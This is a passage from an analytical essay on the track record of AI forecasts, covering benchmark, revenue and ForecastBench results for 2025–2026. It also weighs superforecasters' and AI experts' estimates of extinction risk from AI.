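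Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a better test, in which forecasters in the panel's ninth wave gave the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The XPT had a similar question in 2022, and the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The 2022 extinction medians of 0.38% and 3% are the wrong baseline, because forecasters considered extinction much less likely than a catastrophe.

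Even on this question, the superforecasters' answers are easier to compare than the experts'. The XPT's experts were unusually interested in existential risk, and LEAP's are a broader group, so a lower expert median in 2026 could come entirely from the change of panel.

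## 2025 and 2026: whether newer forecasts were still too low

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen Minerva, GPT-4 and o1, and could see how far earlier forecasts had fallen short. Several groups then made new forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. Those who already expected fast progress predicted 2025 test scores well, but nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The broader panels of experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress on most of the tests scored so far.

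### A survey about 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and another group, the AI Futures Project. Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as improving a small language model. A score of 0 matches the code that the system starts with, and 1 matches a human expert.
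- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects.
- Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Record at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
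|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. Results averaged about 6.6 points above the median forecast, so the forecasts were still somewhat too low on average, entirely because of Cybench and OSWorld.

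Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people had written for their forecasts. For Cybench, some stressed the test's difficulty and did not project its trend. Many also thought companies would hide high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might look dangerous. For SWE-bench Verified, the only test where the median forecast was too high, people argued that companies train specifically for it and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the maximum.

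The RE-Bench result could understate what AI could do at the time. The score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had scored two strong rivals, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some respondents had also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven problems.

The survey drew on a different kind of group, so its results don't show that forecasters in general had learned from their mistakes. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. By contrast, the XPT superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. Among the survey's respondents, who were already following AI closely, those who expected machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

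### Dangerous abilities, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy level would do the same, and only 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

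Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI agrees. But the level could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, and these respondents underestimated that possibility. Epoch AI links this to an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models would help. A model matched expert virologists sooner than they had expected.

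The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated August 2024 figure for OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Applying the median respondent's growth rate to that total would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had projected two- to threefold growth.

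Ajeya Cotra took the same survey and came third. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from about 2% to 24%. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, and the result was about $30.5 billion. Her forecast was about 3.6 times the survey's starting figure. Multiplying $6.4 billion by the same factor would have given about $23 billion.

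Cotra points out that this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than the spending figures from 2024, because customers have to decide that the product is worth paying for. But revenue doesn't measure how much the customers gained. The survey's forecasters also overestimated another real-world measure, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

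### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including one for the time horizon estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that forecast already seemed clearly too low to her.

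She also named two tasks in each of five areas. She gave the easier one about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year, and the harder one about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) contains her assessment of all ten as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours' play | Not done |
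| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

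Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after the best had scored 35 and failed the sixth problem. On the harder mathematics task, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software verified them. Other people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write a publishable paper, so she counts the prediction as beaten only "in spirit".

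Cotra concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence for this than she suggests in her summary. Her probabilities implied that about four easier tasks and one harder one would be possible by 31 December. By mid-August, two of the easier tasks were done and a third probably was, with one harder task in dispute. That is consistent with her original probabilities, or slightly ahead of them. Her case for faster progress relies more on how early the mathematics results came.

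Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help judge the tasks, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. She also chose tasks that are easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI than most work. But people she respects had told her in January that the predictions were probably too optimistic.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is a better test of whether experts and superforecasters had adjusted. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably substantially underestimating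 progress, but noted that scores on later sets may be lower because the test's problems keep changing.

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, participants forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time on METR's test by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. For the experts' and superforecasters' medians to be right, the record would have to rise by only a little more than a tenth in the remaining seven months.

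In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores more of the panel's questions. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts. He had forecast a FrontierMath record of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel. The actual record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

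He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is higher than the institute's figure, probably because the two scores cover different sets of problems. His forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was too low by either figure. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

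Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the slowest, AI experts as somewhat better, and AI company leaders as slightly too optimistic. The order of superforecasters and experts was the same in the XPT. But the superforecasters' forecast for METR's test was slightly higher than the experts', so the order may no longer hold on every question.

He says his own forecasts were low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

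His other mistake was to assume that test scores rise by equal steps. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 10% after two years, while doubling every six months gives 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but a forecaster who adds points will make forecasts that are far too low in the early years. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he thinks his forecasts improved after that.

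Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP, which has been correct.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. These researchers had already seen GPT-4 and o1. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody has formally validated it, and Todd expects that could take years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of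 2027. Even if the solution turns out to be wrong, the researchers' date looks much too late, because by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems.

### Extending the line on ForecastBench

Another way to forecast is to assume the recent trend will continue. On the XPT questions that had resolved by 2025, individual forecasters did not beat this method, and even the group medians didn't clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the method on a question about forecasting itself.

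ForecastBench, the institute's test, asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are about figures in public databases, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual in the next month. The other half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

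In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. The line the researchers fitted reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that models would take 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two.

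In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

| Questions | Date projected in October 2025 | 95% interval | When AI drew level |
|---|---|---|---|
| From databases | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 | May 2026 |
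| From prediction platforms | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 | About July 2026 |
| Both together | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | July 2026 |

The combined date was later than either of the separate dates, presumably because a single system has to do well on both kinds of question, and in 2025 different models led on each. AI drew level overall about four months earlier than forecast, well within the interval.

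This is a better result than most of the human forecasts in this period, but the line was based on somewhat different systems from those that drew level in 2026. In 2025 the models on ForecastBench worked from simple instructions and had no access to news, which Bastani and colleagues warned probably understated what AI could do. The 2026 systems could search for information and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems and will match top humans by the end of the year. If so, the line was close to right for the kind of system it described.

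### Has AI really drawn level?

The institute makes the cautious claim that the results fit equality better than an AI lead. Its statistical test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap this large would often appear by chance if the two were equally accurate. The data can't show whether they are equally accurate or one is slightly better.

The main weakness of the comparison is its human data. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and no current system has answered the same questions. The institute has to link their results to those of current systems through a chain of older models that overlap in time, a method it acknowledges grows less reliable each year. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that it is unfair to compare a two-year-old human result with systems that keep improving. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters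 for autumn 2026.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 article made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the human score puts the model at a disadvantage. The human score is the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than an individual forecast. This matters less for Cassi, which combines several models.

Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows each entrant the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In 2025 the predictions of GPT-4.5, then the best model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

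Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates what an entrant would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price. ForecastBench takes the squared error of each forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It averages these differences, adds back the market's average squared error *C*, takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. Someone who could submit the due-date price would score (1 − √*C*) × 100, which is 72.3 with *C* at about 0.077. Entrants see a price that is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying it gives about 70.9.

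On this scale the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both did better than they would have by copying the market price. Of the 527 entrants that had enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price they had seen. Only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better at the confidence level Dominus used, and with so many entrants, chance alone could produce about two such results. After a correction for this, no entrant's lead over the market was statistically significant, including that of the superforecasters, who had only 57 resolved market questions.

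Copying the market price explains why many systems built on ordinary models score well. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying does not explain Cassi's position, because the superforecasters also saw the price and did no better than Cassi.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because *C* rose, as newer questions proved harder for the market. Comparing an AI score from August with the human score from April would therefore have given the wrong answer.

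Two other results favour the sceptics. The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, which the newspaper took as a sign that the system could not tell when the market was wrong. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price (2026)*, a preprint not reviewed by any journal, reports that the leading models added almost no information to market prices in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added clearly more. Its human forecasts come from the same single round of 2024.

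Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of the old human score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten Metaculus professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places.

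These contests are small. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions in the spring, which is too few to detect a modest difference. The contests are still more convincing than studies that test a model on past events. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of such research, gives a reason to distrust those studies, which is that information about the outcome often leaks into what the model can see.

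In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its ordinary users by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enter such systems, compares these wins to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026). A year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

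All these contests use ordinary questions that resolve within months. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first, the systems did much worse. Astral Codex Ten reports that in late 2026, people at the institute still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

### The XPT questions due in 2030

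The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The table lists the main ones, as named by the Forecasting Research Institute, along with forecasts of test scores and training cost for the same year.

| Question for 2030 | What forecasters said in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will Nick Bostrom have affirmed that AGI exists? | Superforecasters 1%, AI experts 9% | Open |
| When will the first advanced AI appear? | Medians of 2060 and 2046 | Open |
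| Best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Little difference between the groups | MATH record at 94.8% by the end of 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training run | Superforecasters' median about $100 million | Estimated at $178 million by October 2024 |
| US computer research spending, software's share of US GDP, and labour-force participation in rich countries | Not yet scored | Open; no large effect of AI on GDP or jobs so far |
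| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | For 2024, $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 in 2024 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air each year | For 2024, 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) and 0.60 (experts) | 0.01 million tonnes in 2024 |
| Global temperature, and solar and wind power's share of electricity | Not yet scored | Open |
| International health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths | About two, from both groups | Open |
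| Use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties | Not yet scored | Open |

Unlike the AI forecasts, the climate forecasts overestimated progress. Forecasters expected hydrogen to be much cheaper and carbon capture much larger in 2024 than they were, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters on both. So neither group generally underestimates technology.

The two groups' forecasts differed most, as a ratio, on the Bostrom question, but its answer may not be very informative. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, nine times the superforecasters' 1%. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a difference that would hardly count as evidence for either group.

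## Whether the record should lower the weight of superforecasters' extinction estimates

The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and waiting won't help much. If humanity survives until 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1, because they gave that outcome 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. Choosing between the two numbers therefore requires indirect evidence. The AI questions that have already resolved are the closest thing to a test, though people disagree about how much the results should count.

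Some would discount the superforecasters' estimate heavily. Early versions of this argument appear in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant thought the low estimates were no strong reason for anyone to change their views until somebody could explain why the groups disagreed so much. Another knew excellent forecasters, including the Samotsvety group, who thought the risk was much higher. Someone replied that Samotsvety had a better record than the median superforecaster, especially on AI. The questions about 2024 test scores and the Olympiad were still open then, so people who hold this view now have better evidence for it.

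Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in July 2023 that the main news since the tournament was that AI might arrive sooner. This could raise the superforecasters' estimate only a little, because most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was higher, at 33%, and the tournament lowered it only to between 20% and 25%.

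Others would leave the weight unchanged. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results from the tournament to show who was right. After scoring the first 38 questions, the institute concluded in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. One commenter on the institute's smaller study of AI risk went further and argued for deferring to the superforecasters. If an argument for high risk fails to persuade smart people chosen for their good predictions, the commenter wrote, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

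### How much evidence do the four AI questions provide?

The AI experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. By the Forecasting Research Institute's calculation, the experts gave 21.4% against the superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH, 25% against 7.2% on MMLU, 43.5% against 20.1% on QuALITY and 8.6% against 2.3% on the Olympiad. The ratio was therefore 2.3 to 1 on MATH, 3.5 to 1 on MMLU, 2.2 to 1 on QuALITY and 3.7 to 1 on the Olympiad. We can use ratios like these to decide how far to shift trust from one group to the other. For example, someone who trusted both groups equally before the MATH result would trust the experts 2.3 times as much as the superforecasters after it.

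If the four questions were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. Someone who started with equal trust in both groups would then put more than 98% of it in the experts.

But the questions aren't independent, because general improvements in language models help on all of them. If the four results count as a single observation, the right figure is the typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, or about 3 to 1. The true figure is probably between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, because writing an Olympiad proof and answering questions about a short story take different abilities. A common statistical rule treats four measurements with a correlation of 0.5 as equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. With that correlation, the evidence favours the experts by about 5 to 1.

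Even these figures may be too high, because the probabilities seem to be tail probabilities, the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. The multiplication is strictly valid only for likelihoods, the chance each forecaster gave to that exact result.

A forecaster can give more probability than another to a result at least as high as the actual one, but less to the actual result itself. Suppose the best score achieved on a test is 90. One forecaster spread a 20% chance evenly over scores from 90 to 100, or 2% per point. Another spread a 10% chance evenly over scores from 90 to 92, or 5% per point, and gave no chance to higher scores. The first gave twice as much probability to "90 or more", but the second gave two and a half times as much to the score that occurred.

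We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that both groups' forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide. The four ratios then fall to about 1.8, 2.3, 1.4 and 2.9. Their product is about 16 to 1 instead of 65 to 1, and the typical ratio is about 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The widths probably weren't quite equal. Steinhardt noticed that the experts' range on the test scores was narrower above the median, and a narrower forecast gives more probability to each score near its centre. The correct ratios may therefore be somewhat higher.

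An advantage of 2 or 3 to 1 is a real but not overwhelming reason to trust the experts more about AI progress. The experts also underestimated all four results, so the evidence shows only that they were less wrong than the superforecasters.

### Correcting only for the speed of AI

Another approach keeps the superforecasters' reasoning but replaces their view of how fast AI will develop. Participants didn't forecast extinction on the assumption of early AGI during the tournament, but the organisers asked about it in a follow-up survey, and Hadshar reports the median answers. As before, "AGI" in the survey meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour, and "transformative AI" meant a jump of more than 15% in world output.

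| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the usual 0.38% and 3% because they cover only people who answered the survey. The superforecasters' estimate rose by a factor of about 4.4 when they assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070. If the full group had reacted the same way, its 0.38% would have become at least 1.5%, which is still only half of the experts' 3%.

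The superforecasters answered 1%, and the 1.5% is an extrapolation. The institute's report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, compares that 1% with the full group's 0.38%, which makes the increase look smaller than it was among the people who answered both questions.

The wording of the survey makes even the fourfold increase uncertain. In the tournament, participants forecast extinction caused by AI, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. In the survey they gave "the probability of human extinction" if AGI had arrived by 2070, and the question did not require AI to be the cause. The institute treats the answers as estimates of AI risk, but some respondents may have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. If many of them took the survey question to cover any cause, the assumption of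 early AGI may have changed their estimates of AI risk much less than the table implies.

The correction also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive by 2070. If the superforecasters who answered the survey put the chance of that at 13%, the median given in Hadshar's article on AI timelines, then AGI at a 1% risk contributes 0.13 points of their 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the other 87%, which implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. If the evidence since 2022 should have raised their probability of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50%, their estimate of extinction would rise to about 0.55%. At 80%, it would rise to about 0.8%. These figures are rough, because medians from a group don't have to fit together as one person's probabilities should. They suggest that 1% is close to the highest estimate this correction can give these respondents, unless AGI arrives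 well before 2070.

The record may be a reason to give these estimates less weight. If the superforecasters imagined AGI arriving around 2070, their answers imply a 1% risk in the first 30 years after it arrived and 3% in the first 130. If AGI instead arrived in 2030, 70 years would remain before 2100, and the risk by then would be about 1.8%, assuming it builds up evenly between those two points. But someone who thinks the danger depends on how well society has prepared might expect a larger increase, because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. Alexander mentions this argument, but he doubts that people who put the risk at 0.4% were thinking about it.

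He also tried a correction that doesn't depend on the survey. Between the summer of 2022 and July 2023, the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity rose from 6% to 15%. Revising the superforecasters' estimates by the same factor would raise their 2.13% for such a catastrophe to about 5%, and their 0.38% for extinction to 0.95%. The extinction figure is then close to their answer in the survey. The match may be a coincidence, because Alexander suspects that Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk.

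The experts' estimates need a correction for speed too, since they also expected AI to develop too slowly. Their median tripled when they assumed AGI by 2070 and rose by half when they assumed transformative AI. Multiplying their 3% estimate in the tournament by those factors gives 9% and 4.5%. Correcting both groups raises both estimates but leaves a large gap between them. Among the people who answered the survey, the experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters' with no assumption, six times assuming AGI and three times assuming transformative AI. Different views about speed therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the survey is too small and its wording too loose to show how much.

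### What different weights do to the estimate

Someone who trusts both groups to some extent needs a way to combine the superforecasters' 0.38% with the experts' 3%. When probabilities differ by a large factor, forecasters often use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here it is √(0.38 × 3), or about 1.1%, which is above the lower estimate by the same factor as it is below the higher one. Giving the experts three times as much weight means raising their number to the power of 0.75 and the superforecasters' to the power of 0.25 before multiplying, which gives about 1.8%.

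The ordinary average is also defensible. It suits a case where one group is right and we don't know which, so each group's weight is the probability that it is right. The ratios from the four AI questions would be evidence about those probabilities. The geometric mean is more suitable if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity.

| Weight on experts and superforecasters | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
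|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Equal | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 65 to 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Someone who trusted the superforecasters three times as much as the experts because of their earlier record, and who then treated the four AI results as 3 to 1 evidence for the experts, would weight the two groups equally. Their estimate would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%, or from 1.0% to 1.7% with the ordinary average. Ignoring the superforecasters entirely would raise it only to the experts' 3%. The choice between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 seems very important for judging who forecast AI better, but it changes the combined estimate by less than a factor of two.

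The superforecasters' earlier record may also be a weaker reason for giving them extra weight than it seems. According to a commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, the main study cited to show that superforecasters beat experts combined the two groups' forecasts differently. The researchers used the Good Judgment Project's own algorithm for the amateur forecasters, while the experts traded on a prediction market with little activity. When both groups used prediction markets, their accuracy was similar. If the commenter is right, part of the advantage came from the way the researchers combined the forecasts.

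The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. If we fully correct their extinction estimate for that error and also give the estimate less weight because of it, we count the same evidence twice.

Whether the remaining differences matter depends on the decision. Karger points out that ratios matter when estimating expected harm, because the probability is multiplied by the size of the harm. Moving from 0.38% to 1.8% makes the expected harm almost five times as large. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed limit. If a policy aimed to keep the risk of extinction below 5%, both 0.38% and 1.8% would be under the limit.

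For some decisions, the weights hardly matter. Hadshar reports that both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of the time of 100 new researchers, if dividing it among the different risks to humanity. Superforecasters ranked AI below nuclear weapons only once, in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no spending on these risks. A person can therefore think that extinction from AI is very unlikely and still believe that too little is spent on preventing it.

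### The missing link between accuracy and risk estimates

The most direct test of whether the record should change the weights is whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in their views of risk.

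Karger had expected this. In 2024 he predicted "a muddy picture" and described an earlier analysis in which the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median forecasts on short-run questions. When two groups make almost the same forecasts, no result can favour one over the other.

That seems to conflict with the experts' clear lead on the four AI questions. But the experts probably led because they knew more about AI, not because they were more worried about it. Karger thought that even experts who disagreed about the future cost of the largest training runs did not disagree much about risk. The four AI questions show that the experts as a group knew more about recent progress, but nobody has shown that the people who forecast that progress best also thought extinction more likely. This makes it hard to justify discounting the superforecasters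 heavily.

The institute's null result makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. With 169 participants, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Only about 30 of the AI experts gave extinction forecasts, and in a group that small, chance correlations could reach nearly 0.4, so even a moderately strong relationship among the experts might not show up.

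Measurement error also hides relationships. Many questions resolved the way almost everyone expected, so scores on them are an imperfect measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3. If differences in skill explain only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores, and stable opinions explain 70% of the variation in risk estimates, we would expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.14. In a group of 169 people, that would usually look like chance.

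The mix of questions matters more. Only four of the 38 were about AI, and the others covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. If an AI expert was half a standard deviation more accurate on the four AI questions and no better on the other 34, the average advantage would be about 0.05 standard deviations, too small to notice. This may be why the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall, even though the experts did better on AI.

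The mix of questions may even have hidden a real relationship between accuracy and extinction estimates. A participant who generally expected rapid change would have done well on AI but badly on climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast, and so scored about average. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually predicted little change would have scored well on those, and the same habit leads to a low estimate of extinction. Because that habit would have raised scores on the institute's test, the lack of any correlation doesn't support the superforecasters' estimates either.

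A better test would use only the AI questions and look for a link within each group. It would still have just four related questions per person, so it could detect only a strong link.

Hadshar reports that in both groups, the people who were best at predicting one another's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among those in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. If this skill carries over to predicting the future, even the median of 0.38% for all superforecasters is too high.

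There is no good evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. They were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, which would help them guess each other's answers even if they knew nothing special about the future.

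Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. They think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when embarrassing feedback is far away. This is a reason to be cautious about the experts' higher estimates, but a person could be right about the danger while wrongly assuming that most others agree.

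### Did the experts simply expect more change?

The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected more change in general. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in hydrogen and carbon capture, but those forecasts were less accurate. Someone who always predicts rapid change will be right whenever change is rapid, even without understanding why it happens. If this explains the experts' lead on AI, the lead is weak evidence about their judgement of extinction.

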